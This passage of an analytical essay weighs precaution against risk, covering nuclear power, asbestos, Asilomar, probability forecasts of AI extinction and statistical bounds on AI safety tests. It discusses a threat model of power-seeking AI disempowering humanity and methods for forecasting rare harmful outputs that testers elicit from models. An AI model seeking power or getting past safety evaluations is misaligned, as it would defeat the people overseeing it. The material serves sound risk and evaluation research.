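Neither list is a random sample. The list of 88 consists of warnings that critics believed were false, so we might expect it to contain more false alarms than a typical set of warnings. That makes the low count stronger evidence that false alarms are rare. But the list omits false alarms that nobody complained about, and most of its cases came from only four sources. Hansen and Tickner also conclude that false alarms are rare compared with real dangers that regulators missed. Their method can't establish this because they didn't search for missed dangers in the same way. The agency's first volume of *Late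 lessons*, published in 2001, contained only ignored warnings that its editors had selected.

These counts are even less useful for judging arguments from mere possibility. The warnings about saccharin and swine flu were based on evidence, from sick rats in the first case and sick soldiers in the second. Possible disasters for which nobody has any evidence rarely become public controversies and hardly ever lead to regulation, so they don't appear on either list. People can also invent any number of them, so nobody can calculate what share come true. Both lists also leave out promised benefits that never arrived.

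### The hidden costs of precaution

Counting false alarms gives a trivial one the same weight as a damaging one. Some critics think a few precautions have done enormous damage, mostly to people who never learned what had harmed them. One example is deaths from food poisoning that irradiating food would have prevented. Hansen and Tickner reply that better hygiene could have prevented much of the same illness, which is a fair point where producers did improve their hygiene.

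Nuclear power is the critics' most serious example. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down its nuclear power stations and burned more fossil fuel, which raised electricity prices. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) found that people then used less energy and more died in very cold weather. It estimated that the higher prices caused more deaths than the accident. The abstract of a later version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, reports the deaths from cold but not this comparison.

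The comparison is also strange. Neidell and colleagues attributed 1,232 deaths to the evacuation around Fukushima and a projected 130 to radiation, so about nine in ten of the "accident" deaths came from another precaution. Shutting down the other reactors couldn't undo an accident that had already happened, so the comparison should use the number of people those reactors would have killed if they had kept running.

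A rough calculation suggests that the shutdown prevented few deaths from accidents. Hansson's *Evaluating the Uncertainties* counts four reactor explosions, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, or 1 in 3,750 reactor-years. At that rate, Japan's fifty or so reactors would have one about every 75 years. If each explosion killed as many people as the whole Fukushima accident, the average would be about 18 deaths a year. Neidell and colleagues estimated that, if their results held for the whole country, deaths from cold would exceed the accident's total within four years, which implies about 340 a year. The case against a long shutdown therefore looks strong, although another accident could be much worse, and a short shutdown for inspections would cause far fewer deaths from cold.

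In a preliminary paper, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) examine why countries built so few reactors after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. According to Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives*, they estimate that the accident led to 389 fewer plants, and that people in democracies lost more than 318 million years of life to the resulting air pollution, 141 million of them in the United States. These figures assume that construction would otherwise have continued along its earlier trend, which is doubtful for the United States. According to Hansen and Tickner, American utilities had postponed 122 of 191 planned or unfinished reactors by late 1975 and cancelled nine more, largely because borrowing had become expensive and demand for electricity was growing slowly. Fear of accidents may have shortened many lives, but it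 was not the only reason reactors went unbuilt.

### Is Europe more cautious than America?

The political scientist David Vogel argued in *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), using a selection of prominent cases, that American rules on health, safety and the environment were stricter than Europe's from 1960 to 1990, and that European rules then became the stricter ones. If he is right, neither side was consistently more cautious, so we can't compare their overall records to see whether caution leads to better results.

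In *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) used a random sample instead. They compiled a list of 2,878 risks from published studies, drew 100 at random, and judged whether Europe or the United States had the stricter rules on each in every year from 1970 to 2004. On average there was no significant difference. Europe became relatively stricter on 21 of the risks and the United States on 14. Only five showed the complete reversal that Vogel described.

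The sample was more representative than a handful of famous cases, but the scores were crude. They reflected laws as written, not how well anyone enforced them, and a rule about a trivial danger counted as much as one about a major danger. Some rules were hard to rank. For example, the United States allowed ozone in the air to exceed its limit once a year, while the European Union set a lower limit but allowed 26 breaches. For 12 of the 100 risks, the researchers found no rules on either side and scored a tie.

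Jonathan Wiener and others extended this work in a 2011 book, *The Reality of Precaution*. *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues, 2013), a reply to the book's reviewers, described a pattern of selective caution. Europe had become more precautionary about genetically modified food, toxic chemicals and climate change, while the United States had become more so about mad cow disease, fine particles in the air, smoking and terrorism.

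This is good evidence that neither Europe nor the United States can serve as a test of precaution in general. If Europeans live longer or American companies grow faster, the difference doesn't show whether caution is beneficial, because neither side was cautious about everything. Researchers would have to compare the two one risk at a time. Rough equality in caution also doesn't show that both had the right amount, since both could have had too much or too little.

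### A pause that biologists lifted

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to insert DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that such bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment.

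In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they didn't already have, and putting DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The letter described the danger as potential rather than demonstrated. This was close to an argument from mere possibility, but Berg and his colleagues asked only for a temporary halt to some of the work in a small field.

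About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California the following February. Most agreed to resume the work, with stricter safeguards for experiments they suspected were more dangerous. These safeguards included more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the lab. The scientists agreed to keep deferring the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules along these lines in 1976.

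A team led by Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin then tested the danger directly. In a high-security laboratory, they gave mice weakened *E. coli* carrying the DNA of a virus that causes tumours in mice, and in 1979 they reported that the mice did not become infected. The NIH relaxed its rules in stages from that year, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments. In 1982, American regulators approved human insulin made by altered bacteria.

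Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can stop promising work because of a suspicion and start again when they know more, but it doesn't show that the pause prevented a disaster. This research has caused no known epidemic, but we would expect the same if it had never been very dangerous, and most of the experiments probably weren't. The early rules for those experiments may therefore count as a false alarm. They are not among the 88 cases, which shows how easily a search for complaints can miss a false alarm. The NIH still requires special approval for a few experiments, such as those that add genes for very potent toxins.

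The pause was also unusually easy to arrange. In 1974 few laboratories could do the work, public agencies paid for most of it, and nobody had a product to sell. A pause in AI development would have to restrain companies that compete for customers and investors, and it's hard to think of an experiment that would show when to end it.

### Experts who said it was safe

Reassurances can be wrong too. Core-damage accidents have been about thirteen times as common worldwide as the WASH-1400 study of 1975 predicted. Hansson counted ten in a period when we would expect 0.75 at the predicted rate. Bad luck can't explain the difference. Even if we count the three Fukushima meltdowns as one event, because the same tsunami caused them all, the chance of eight or more accidents at the predicted rate would be only about 1 in 800,000.

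But WASH-1400 examined American light-water reactors, and only one commercial reactor of that kind in the United States has had such an accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979. American plants had run for roughly 4,000 reactor-years when Hansson was writing. At the predicted rate, the chance of at least one accident in that time was about 18 per cent, so the American record is compatible with the prediction, but it is just as compatible with a rate five times higher. The study's figure may have been roughly right for the reactors it examined, though it was a poor guide to reactors worldwide.

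People who quoted a single figure also made the study sound more certain than it was. Hansen and Tickner report that the study put the chance of an accident like Three Mile Island between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 reactor-years. Hansson's worldwide rate of 1 in 1,500 lies within that range. In January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary, after reviewers found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty.

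With asbestos, governments had evidence of actual harm and were slow to act on it. The main events in Britain, where inspectors noticed the danger early, were these:

- **1898:** The factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that asbestos dust was harming workers' health.
- **1930:** A government study of 363 asbestos workers found scarred lungs in about a quarter of them.
- **1931:** New regulations required factories to control the dust, but only in certain processes.
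- **1955:** The epidemiologist Richard Doll reported 11 deaths from lung cancer among 113 men with long exposure, when fewer than one would have been normal.
- **1960:** Doctors in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs.
- **1999:** Britain banned the last common type of asbestos.

Mesothelioma usually appears decades after exposure to asbestos. In the 2010s it still killed about 2,500 people a year in Britain, many of whom had worked with asbestos long after the first warnings. For much of the twentieth century, a manufacturer could truthfully have said that few users of a new asbestos product had fallen ill, because the disease had not had time to develop.

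The asbestos case is famous because the warnings were right, so it can't show how often ignored warnings prove correct. It also gives little support to arguments from mere possibility, because Deane had seen the conditions in the factories, and by 1930 doctors had examined the workers' lungs. Even a government that rejected all warnings based only on what "can" happen would have had ample reason to act.

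## Whether forecasts can put probabilities on AI catastrophe

People often try to strengthen a possibility argument by replacing "can" with a probability, as when one of Hansson's speakers tells a smoker that about half of smokers die from smoking. Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe differ by factors of hundreds or more, and nobody has a reliable way to tell which are closest to the truth. The estimates can still help with some decisions, because a cheap precaution may be worth taking under almost any of them. They give much weaker support to a ban, or to an assurance that no precautions are needed.

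### Three ways to defend a number

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't rely on probability estimates of existential risk from AI, which usually means human extinction or a permanent loss of control over our future. They say a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic of an estimate in only three ways: by counting similar past cases, by deducing it from a theory, or by offering a personal judgement. They think all three fail for this risk.

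Insurers price a driver's policy by estimating risk from past cases. The estimate depends on which other drivers they choose as the reference class, but a different choice might change it by only 20 per cent or so, which is good enough for an insurance company. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no event has a single correct reference class, but they think human extinction caused by AI is so unlike any past event that no choice of class would justify a probability.

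A theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact must be to darken the skies and ruin harvests. People have tried something similar for AI by estimating how much computation the human brain performs and when computers will match it. These estimates depend on much shakier assumptions, and they don't address whether people would lose control of such a system.

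Extrapolation is risky without a theory, even when there are plenty of cases. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, discusses a catalogue of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which the death tolls follow a regular curve. Extending the curve to the whole human race gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next 50 years. But the curve fits death tolls that vary by a factor of about 1,000, and the calculation extends it to tolls roughly 10 million times larger. A slight downward bend in the curve could make the answer a thousand times smaller. The same calculation for AI would be based on far fewer deaths, all caused by systems weaker than the ones people fear.

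That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They don't mind academics or companies making such forecasts, but they object to governments using them. They believe a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Unlike someone who offers odds on a horse race, a government that stops companies from publishing AI models owes people an explanation.

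### How far reference classes can stretch

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, used reference classes to estimate the probability that superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI) will cause human extinction by 2070. He meant this estimate as a *prior*, a starting probability that people could then adjust. It depends heavily on the choice of class, as some of his figures show.

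| Reference class | Frequency or estimate of extinction |
|---|---|
| Species of large animal, soon after humans arrived | 50% |
| The same, averaged over the eight species of great ape | 6% |
| The same, averaged over about 450 species of primate | 0.1% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% to 6% |
| Other alleged threats to humanity, such as asteroids and bioterrorism, over 50 years | At most 0.06% |

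The first three rows all use the fact that about half of all large animal species died out soon after humans reached them. If the arrival of AGI is like the arrival of humans, 50 per cent is the relevant figure. But humans are only one of eight species of great ape, and as far as Freitas-Groff could tell, none of the others has caused an extinction. If AGI is more like a typical great ape, the figure is an eighth as large. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has similarly pointed out that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice.

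The figures for inventions depend on how one counts the inventions. None has caused human extinction, so the frequency so far is zero, but such a short record doesn't prove that the risk is zero. Freitas-Groff used a standard statistical correction that, after *n* inventions and no extinctions, gives a probability of 0.5/(*n* + 1). Counting seven threatening inventions gives about 6 per cent, while counting eighty gives 0.6 per cent. The estimated danger of AI therefore changes if nuclear weapons are listed as several inventions instead of one.

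Freitas-Groff found that different ways of combining the classes gave priors from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages between 0.03 and 4 per cent. He concluded that the danger is too likely to count as a Pascal's mugging but that most of the classes don't make extinction more likely than not. He called the exercise rough and warned against treating it as definitive.

Even this range can help with some decisions. In the earlier example of precautions against a disaster, an inspection was worth its cost if the disaster's probability was above 1 in 5,000, a redesign if it was above 1 in 160, and a ban if it was above 1 in 10. On Freitas-Groff's averages, the inspection is worthwhile, the redesign may or may not be, and the ban isn't. But his full range runs from below the lowest threshold to above the highest, so someone who rejects his weights could defend any of the three decisions or none.

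Narayanan and Kapoor say that comparisons with animals give us no information about whether people can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it. That seems slightly too strong, because many arguments about AI risk start from a general claim that much more intelligent beings tend to displace others, and the history of animals is some evidence for or against that claim. But this evidence can't narrow the probability of catastrophe enough to decide between a redesign and a ban.

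### Carlsmith's six steps

Another approach is to split the catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each. Carlsmith did this in a 2021 report for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, where he estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power in ways nobody intended would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070.

| Step, given the earlier ones | Carlsmith's probability | Running total |
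|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands its own situation | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
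| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, so he avoided the worst version of the multiple-stage fallacy. Good forecasters have gone wrong by multiplying probabilities across stages. In 2015, as titotal recalls, the statistician Nate Silver imagined six stages in the race for the Republican nomination, gave Donald Trump even odds of surviving each, and put his chance of winning at 2 per cent. Silver later accepted that this estimate was far too low.

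Small disagreements about each step can also produce a large disagreement about the total. A critic who halves all six of Carlsmith's figures gets a total of 0.08 per cent, 64 times lower than his. Several people reviewed the report for Open Philanthropy, and their totals ranged from less than 1 in a million to more than 75 per cent. Carlsmith raised his estimate to over 10 per cent in 2022.

The table still helps identify what people disagree about. AI has advanced quickly since 2021, which bears mainly on the first two steps. But if both were certain and the other figures stayed the same, Carlsmith's total would rise only from about 5 to about 10 per cent. Someone whose estimate is far below his probably disagrees about whether powerful AI would be hard to control, and faster progress alone may not change their mind.

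### A tournament about extinction

The most careful attempt to collect personal judgements was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. The others were *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of short-term predictions about events such as elections and wars. The participants wrote down their reasons, tried to persuade each other, and could revise their forecasts.

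The organisers couldn't reward correct forecasts of extinction, since nobody would be alive to receive the reward. They instead used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. This works if careful thought brings everyone closer to the truth, because the truth is then the best guess about other people's answers. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it works for AI extinction, where more thought may not bring anyone closer to the truth. Later participants could also simply copy a published median.

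These were the groups' estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. A quarter of each group gave an estimate below the lower figure, and a quarter gave one above the upper figure.

| | Lower figure | Median | Upper figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the median expert thought extinction was about eight times as likely as the median superforecaster did. Four months of discussion barely changed either side's views, despite rewards for sharing good arguments. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm their existing beliefs because a forecast about the distant future was unlikely to embarrass them. Some evidence for this is that the people most worried about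 AI made unusually extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run. This group also overestimated how worried other participants would be.

The wording of the question may matter even more than who answers it. titotal quotes a survey in which the institute put the same question to 912 American college graduates, whose median answer was 2 per cent, close to the experts' figure. In a follow-up survey, the institute first gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". Their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

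At least one of these two medians must be far off. The survey is a strong reason to ignore public polls that ask for a percentage without testing other formats. It doesn't show that experts would be as easily swayed, since they had thought about the question for months.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasts of AI extinction are probably too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. These biases are plausible, but others could make estimates too low. For example, titotal mentions that people tend to assume the future will resemble the present and want to avoid frightening information. Narayanan and Kapoor find the reasons for underestimation less persuasive and deliberately leave them out, arguing that anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom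 has to justify the estimate behind the restriction. That may be a fair rule for deciding who must justify a law, but it doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low.

### What the short-term questions showed

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

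| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21% | 9% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 44% | 20% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 9% | 2% |

Experts' forecasts about technology can be less accurate than superforecasters', so even if the experts understand AI better, that is not enough reason to trust their 3 per cent over the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were further off. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 60 times as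 much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did. Hopeful forecasts from people who work on a technology therefore deserve as much checking as alarming ones.

The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The institute found no significant link between a participant's accuracy on these questions and their estimate of any long-term risk, including extinction.

The average participant also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and another that extends the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule that always predicts no change will score very well on questions about catastrophe as long as no catastrophe has occurred. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts.

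In 2026, drawing on a newer panel of experts, the institute said that recent benchmark results suggested the typical expert was still substantially underestimating AI progress. This is a good reason to expect powerful AI sooner than the typical expert does. As Carlsmith's table shows, it is a weaker reason to scale up their estimates of extinction risk, because a system's high scores on mathematics tests don't show whether people can keep control of it.

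### Why a good record may not help

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even an excellent record couldn't show that a forecaster is good at judging very small probabilities. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who always know the true probability of an event. F reports it, but G never gives a figure below 1 per cent, even when the truth is 1 in a million.

Suppose F and G each forecast many events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a judge uses the *logarithmic score*, which penalises forecasters more heavily the lower the probability they gave to what happened. G's habit affects only the 1 per cent of events with a true probability below 1 per cent. F's average score is better by the order of 0.01 on those events, but only by the order of 0.0001 across all events.

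Luck easily hides such a small difference. After *N* forecasts, chance makes each average score vary by about √(0.1/*N*). With 10 million forecasts, this variation is still 0.0001, as large as F's advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to be confident of telling F from G. Under the *Brier score*, which uses the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, it would take about a trillion.

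They conclude that nobody can detect a forecaster who habitually overestimates rare events, which is true of ordinary tournaments but not of every possible test. An organiser could ask G about 1,000 unrelated events that each have a 1-in-a-million chance. G would give each one 1 per cent and so expect about ten to happen. If none did, the organiser would have strong evidence against G's figures, because the chance of that result would be only about 1 in 23,000 if those figures were right. The organiser still wouldn't know whether G made the same mistake about AI, since someone can exaggerate the danger of lightning and judge AI correctly.

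Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that the logarithmic score penalises a forecaster infinitely for giving zero probability to something that then happens. They think this encourages people with a wide range of estimates to report a figure near the top. Suppose someone thinks the chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000. The best answer under this score is the average, about 5 per cent, which is half the higher figure but about 500 times the lower one. This isn't necessarily an exaggeration, because anyone who goes by expected value should use the same average, given an even chance that the risk is 1 in 10.

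The tournament's organisers knew that it suited some questions badly. A few months before it began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments were a poor match for this subject because accuracy takes so long to measure. Short-term questions are more promising when they are chosen because their answers would change people's minds. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 such questions. If two people agree in advance that a certain event would raise one person's estimate and lower the other's, they will learn something whether or not it happens, even though neither can check the probability of catastrophe itself.

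### Acting on numbers that nobody can check

Defenders of forecasting reply that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts. Someone who calls the risk "negligible" is making one, and readers may take that to mean anything from 1 in 100 to 1 in a billion. Narayanan and Kapoor also make a forecast when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and readers can ask by how much.

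Numbers also let other people check whether someone's beliefs are consistent. Suppose a woman puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 1 in a million, but says she would raise it to 1 in 1,000 if AI helped someone shut down the American power grid. She also thinks such an attack has a 1 per cent chance of happening. These three figures can't all be right. The possibility of an attack alone contributes 1 per cent of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 100,000, so her overall estimate should be at least ten times higher. If she had only said "very unlikely", the inconsistency could have gone unnoticed for years.

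A series of forecasts can also show when experts are becoming more worried. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 to 45 per cent in late January and 70 per cent on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February, so a government watching the forecasts would have had some warning. But forecasters could see Russian troops gathering at the border, and there is no agreed equivalent sign for an AI catastrophe.

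These replies are good reasons to state beliefs as numbers, but they don't make the numbers accurate. Numbers also don't always prevent misunderstanding. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15 per cent. They would require a figure about a thousand times lower to call someone an optimist.

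Unreliable estimates don't justify doing nothing either. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay recommends policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and one reader asked in a comment whether governments should also make sure that their policies would help if the risk is high. The reader's point seems right. A probability that could be 0.01 or 10 per cent shouldn't be treated as zero just because nobody can defend a more exact figure.

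A minister could start with precautions that are worth taking on either side's figures. The superforecasters' median of 0.38 per cent, about 1 in 260, is lower than the experts' figure but far above the 1-in-5,000 threshold for the inspection in the earlier example. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that even the superforecasters may have enormously overestimated the risk. That is possible, but someone who gave the superforecasters' figure only a 1-in-10 chance of being right, and otherwise assumed no danger, would still pay for the inspection.

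Another reader noticed a problem that better forecasts wouldn't solve. A policymaker needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, which can't be worked out from a single probability of doom. For an asteroid, one can estimate the danger if nobody tries to deflect it, then estimate how much a deflection mission would reduce that danger. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful. A forecaster may give a low probability because they think AI is harmless, or because they expect governments to regulate it well. In the second case, using the low figure as a reason not to regulate would undermine the assumption behind it.

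Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer forecasters to predict milestones, such as how AI affects jobs or military spending, because the results would arrive soon enough to show who was right. They warn that making a question precise may mean it no longer measures what people care about. For example, Metaculus users gave a 96 per cent chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, but the question defined this by performance in mathematics, physics and computer science exams.

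### Pricing imaginary disasters

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a way to produce more useful risk estimates. They think the main obstacle is that nobody has a good list of the things that could go wrong, so analysts can't begin to assign probabilities. They would have one group write detailed scenarios and a separate group, experienced in insurance, estimate how likely each scenario is and how large the losses would be.

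Carpenter and colleagues base their proposal on an exercise that the US government already requires of insurers. One year, officials described a hypothetical car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, specifying the explosive, the amount of radioactive caesium and the wind direction. Each insurer had to estimate what it would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. The proposal would extend this exercise to AI. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in New York subway cars, which 5,000 people then use.

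Their procedure has six steps:

1. An agency writes one detailed scenario.
2. Underwriters estimate how likely it is over a given period and how much damage it would do.
3. Meanwhile, they update their estimates for any disasters that really happen.
4. The agency combines the figures into an overall estimate of the risk.
5. It publishes the scenario and the estimate.
6. It writes another scenario, and the process starts again.

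Suppose the underwriters give a scenario a 1-in-2,000 chance of happening each year and expect it to cost $400 billion. This adds $200 million to the expected annual loss. Carpenter and colleagues compare this with an analyst who doesn't do the exercise but has some chance of thinking of the danger anyway. If that chance is 40 per cent, the analyst's estimate will on average be $120 million too low. Each further scenario puts a cost on a danger that nobody had imagined before.

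This comparison assumes that the underwriters are right. Carpenter and colleagues also consider a case where the underwriters misjudge the damage, but they assume that the estimates are as likely to be too high as too low. Psychologists have found that detailed scenarios can make events seem more probable, so the estimates may mostly be too high. Adding more scenarios would then make the total less accurate.

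The Atlanta exercise is also a better precedent for estimating damage than for estimating probability. Insurers were asked mainly what the bomb would cost them, which they could work out from the buildings and workers they insured. They weren't asked how likely the attack was, but for an AI scenario underwriters would have to estimate that too, with no past claims to check their estimates against.

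Keeping the writers and underwriters apart is still sensible, because people who have spent weeks making a story convincing are badly placed to judge how likely it is. An agency could also test whether the story sways the underwriters. It could give one group the full subway scenario and another a single sentence about an AI-assisted chemical attack on any American city, and ask each group how likely its event is. The single sentence covers many more attacks, so it should get the higher probability. If the underwriters rate the subway scenario as more likely, the agency should distrust their figures.

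## What tests of AI models can rule out

Testers can find out whether a particular AI model helps with a particular dangerous task, though nobody can test whether superintelligence would end humanity. One success can be enough to show that the model has a dangerous ability. Failure is weaker evidence that it lacks one, because the testers may have tried too few times or in the wrong way. Since 2025, AI companies have repeatedly had to decide what to do about a model when their tests neither showed a danger nor ruled it out.

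### Turning "could help" into a test

To test a claim such as "this model could help someone make a biological weapon", testers start with a *threat model*, which describes who might cause the harm, how they would do it and where the AI would help. They then choose a task to represent that help and set a threshold for which results count as dangerous. After running the test, they conclude either that the model has the ability (a *rule-in claim*) or that it doesn't (a *rule-out claim*).

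OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes tests of a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run programs. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. Nobody could ethically test that directly, so OpenAI used substitutes. One had 108 questions in which the model had to find and fix serious errors in laboratory procedures. Every model tested scored below 42 per cent, the median for 19 scientists with PhDs. Another had 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, and every model, including the much older GPT-4o, beat the human average of 40 per cent.

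A substitute task may be good for ruling out an ability but poor for confirming it. A model that fails a written virology test probably can't guide a novice through a difficult experiment, but passing doesn't show that it can, because laboratory work also takes manual skill and judgement that the novice lacks. Once every new model passes, the test can no longer rule anything out, and testers need a harder one.

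Testers also need to compare what people can do with and without the model, as in Hansson's test of alternative causes. Researchers call the difference *uplift*.

### What a clean result shows

Suppose testers try 1,000 times to make a model produce dangerous instructions, and it never does. If the model has a probability *p* of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, which is about 0.3 per cent for 1,000 trials. If the true rate were any higher, testers would see no failures less than one time in twenty.

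The table shows what this would mean for a model that people use ten million times a day.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 |

Although 1,000 clean trials can't rule out 30,000 failures a day, they give no reason to expect that many, because the true rate could still be zero. Testers would need 30 million clean trials to lower the bound to one failure a day.

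The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble ordinary use. If all 1,000 were attempts to extract instructions for a weapon, the bound applies only to such attempts. If one use in 100,000 is such an attempt, there would be 100 a day, and the bound would allow about one success every three days instead of 30,000 a day. That could still be far too many if a single success might cause a disaster.

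Trials are often not independent. Testers might run a thousand trials by asking ten questions 100 times each. If the model's failures depend entirely on the question, the testers have in effect run only ten trials, and as many as 26 per cent of all such questions could defeat its safeguards.

In a small test, a model can fail every attempt through bad luck. In one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, ChatGPT agent made 30 unaided attempts to break into the simulated network of an online retailer and never succeeded. The upper bound on its success rate is still about 10 per cent. At that rate, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding within seven attempts.

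OpenAI warns that its usual method of calculating confidence intervals can make them too narrow, for example when a model fails every attempt. The method draws repeated samples from the results the testers already have. If those results are all failures, every sample will also contain only failures, and the calculated interval for the success rate will run from zero to zero.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

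When a test finds no failures, testers can learn more from it by measuring how close the model came to failing. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so a question it refused once might produce a dangerous answer one time in a hundred, or one time in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the question's *elicitation probability*. They use the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest in a much larger set of questions.

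Suppose that in a test of 1,000 questions, the top 1 in 100 have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million, or 10⁻⁶, and the single worst question has a probability of 1 in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, between the top 1 in 100 and the top 1 in 1,000. The method assumes that it will fall by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of questions. The worst of 10,000 questions should then have an exponent of about 2.7, or a probability of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 a probability of about 1 in 60. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

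The researchers tested their forecasting method on several versions of Anthropic's Claude, using questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all the test sizes, however, the average error was a factor of about 50. The method's forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the results. This is an advantage because a forecast that is too low would falsely reassure a developer.

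Jones and colleagues also found that the total risk can be high even when no single question is especially dangerous, because small chances add up over many questions.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence or keyword, which is quick to calculate but differs from the probability that the model gives useful instructions. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, 75 per cent of the forecasts were right about whether the worst question would work more than half the time.

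Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000 and could check the answer, which makes their extrapolation much safer than the one from past terrorist attacks to human extinction, which extended a curve about 10 million times beyond the data. But companies handle billions of questions, and nobody has checked the method at that scale. The method also assumes that future questions will be of the same kind as those in the test. That is reasonable for ordinary users, but a determined attacker will look for a kind of question that the testers never thought of.

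### When a model can do more than its testers saw

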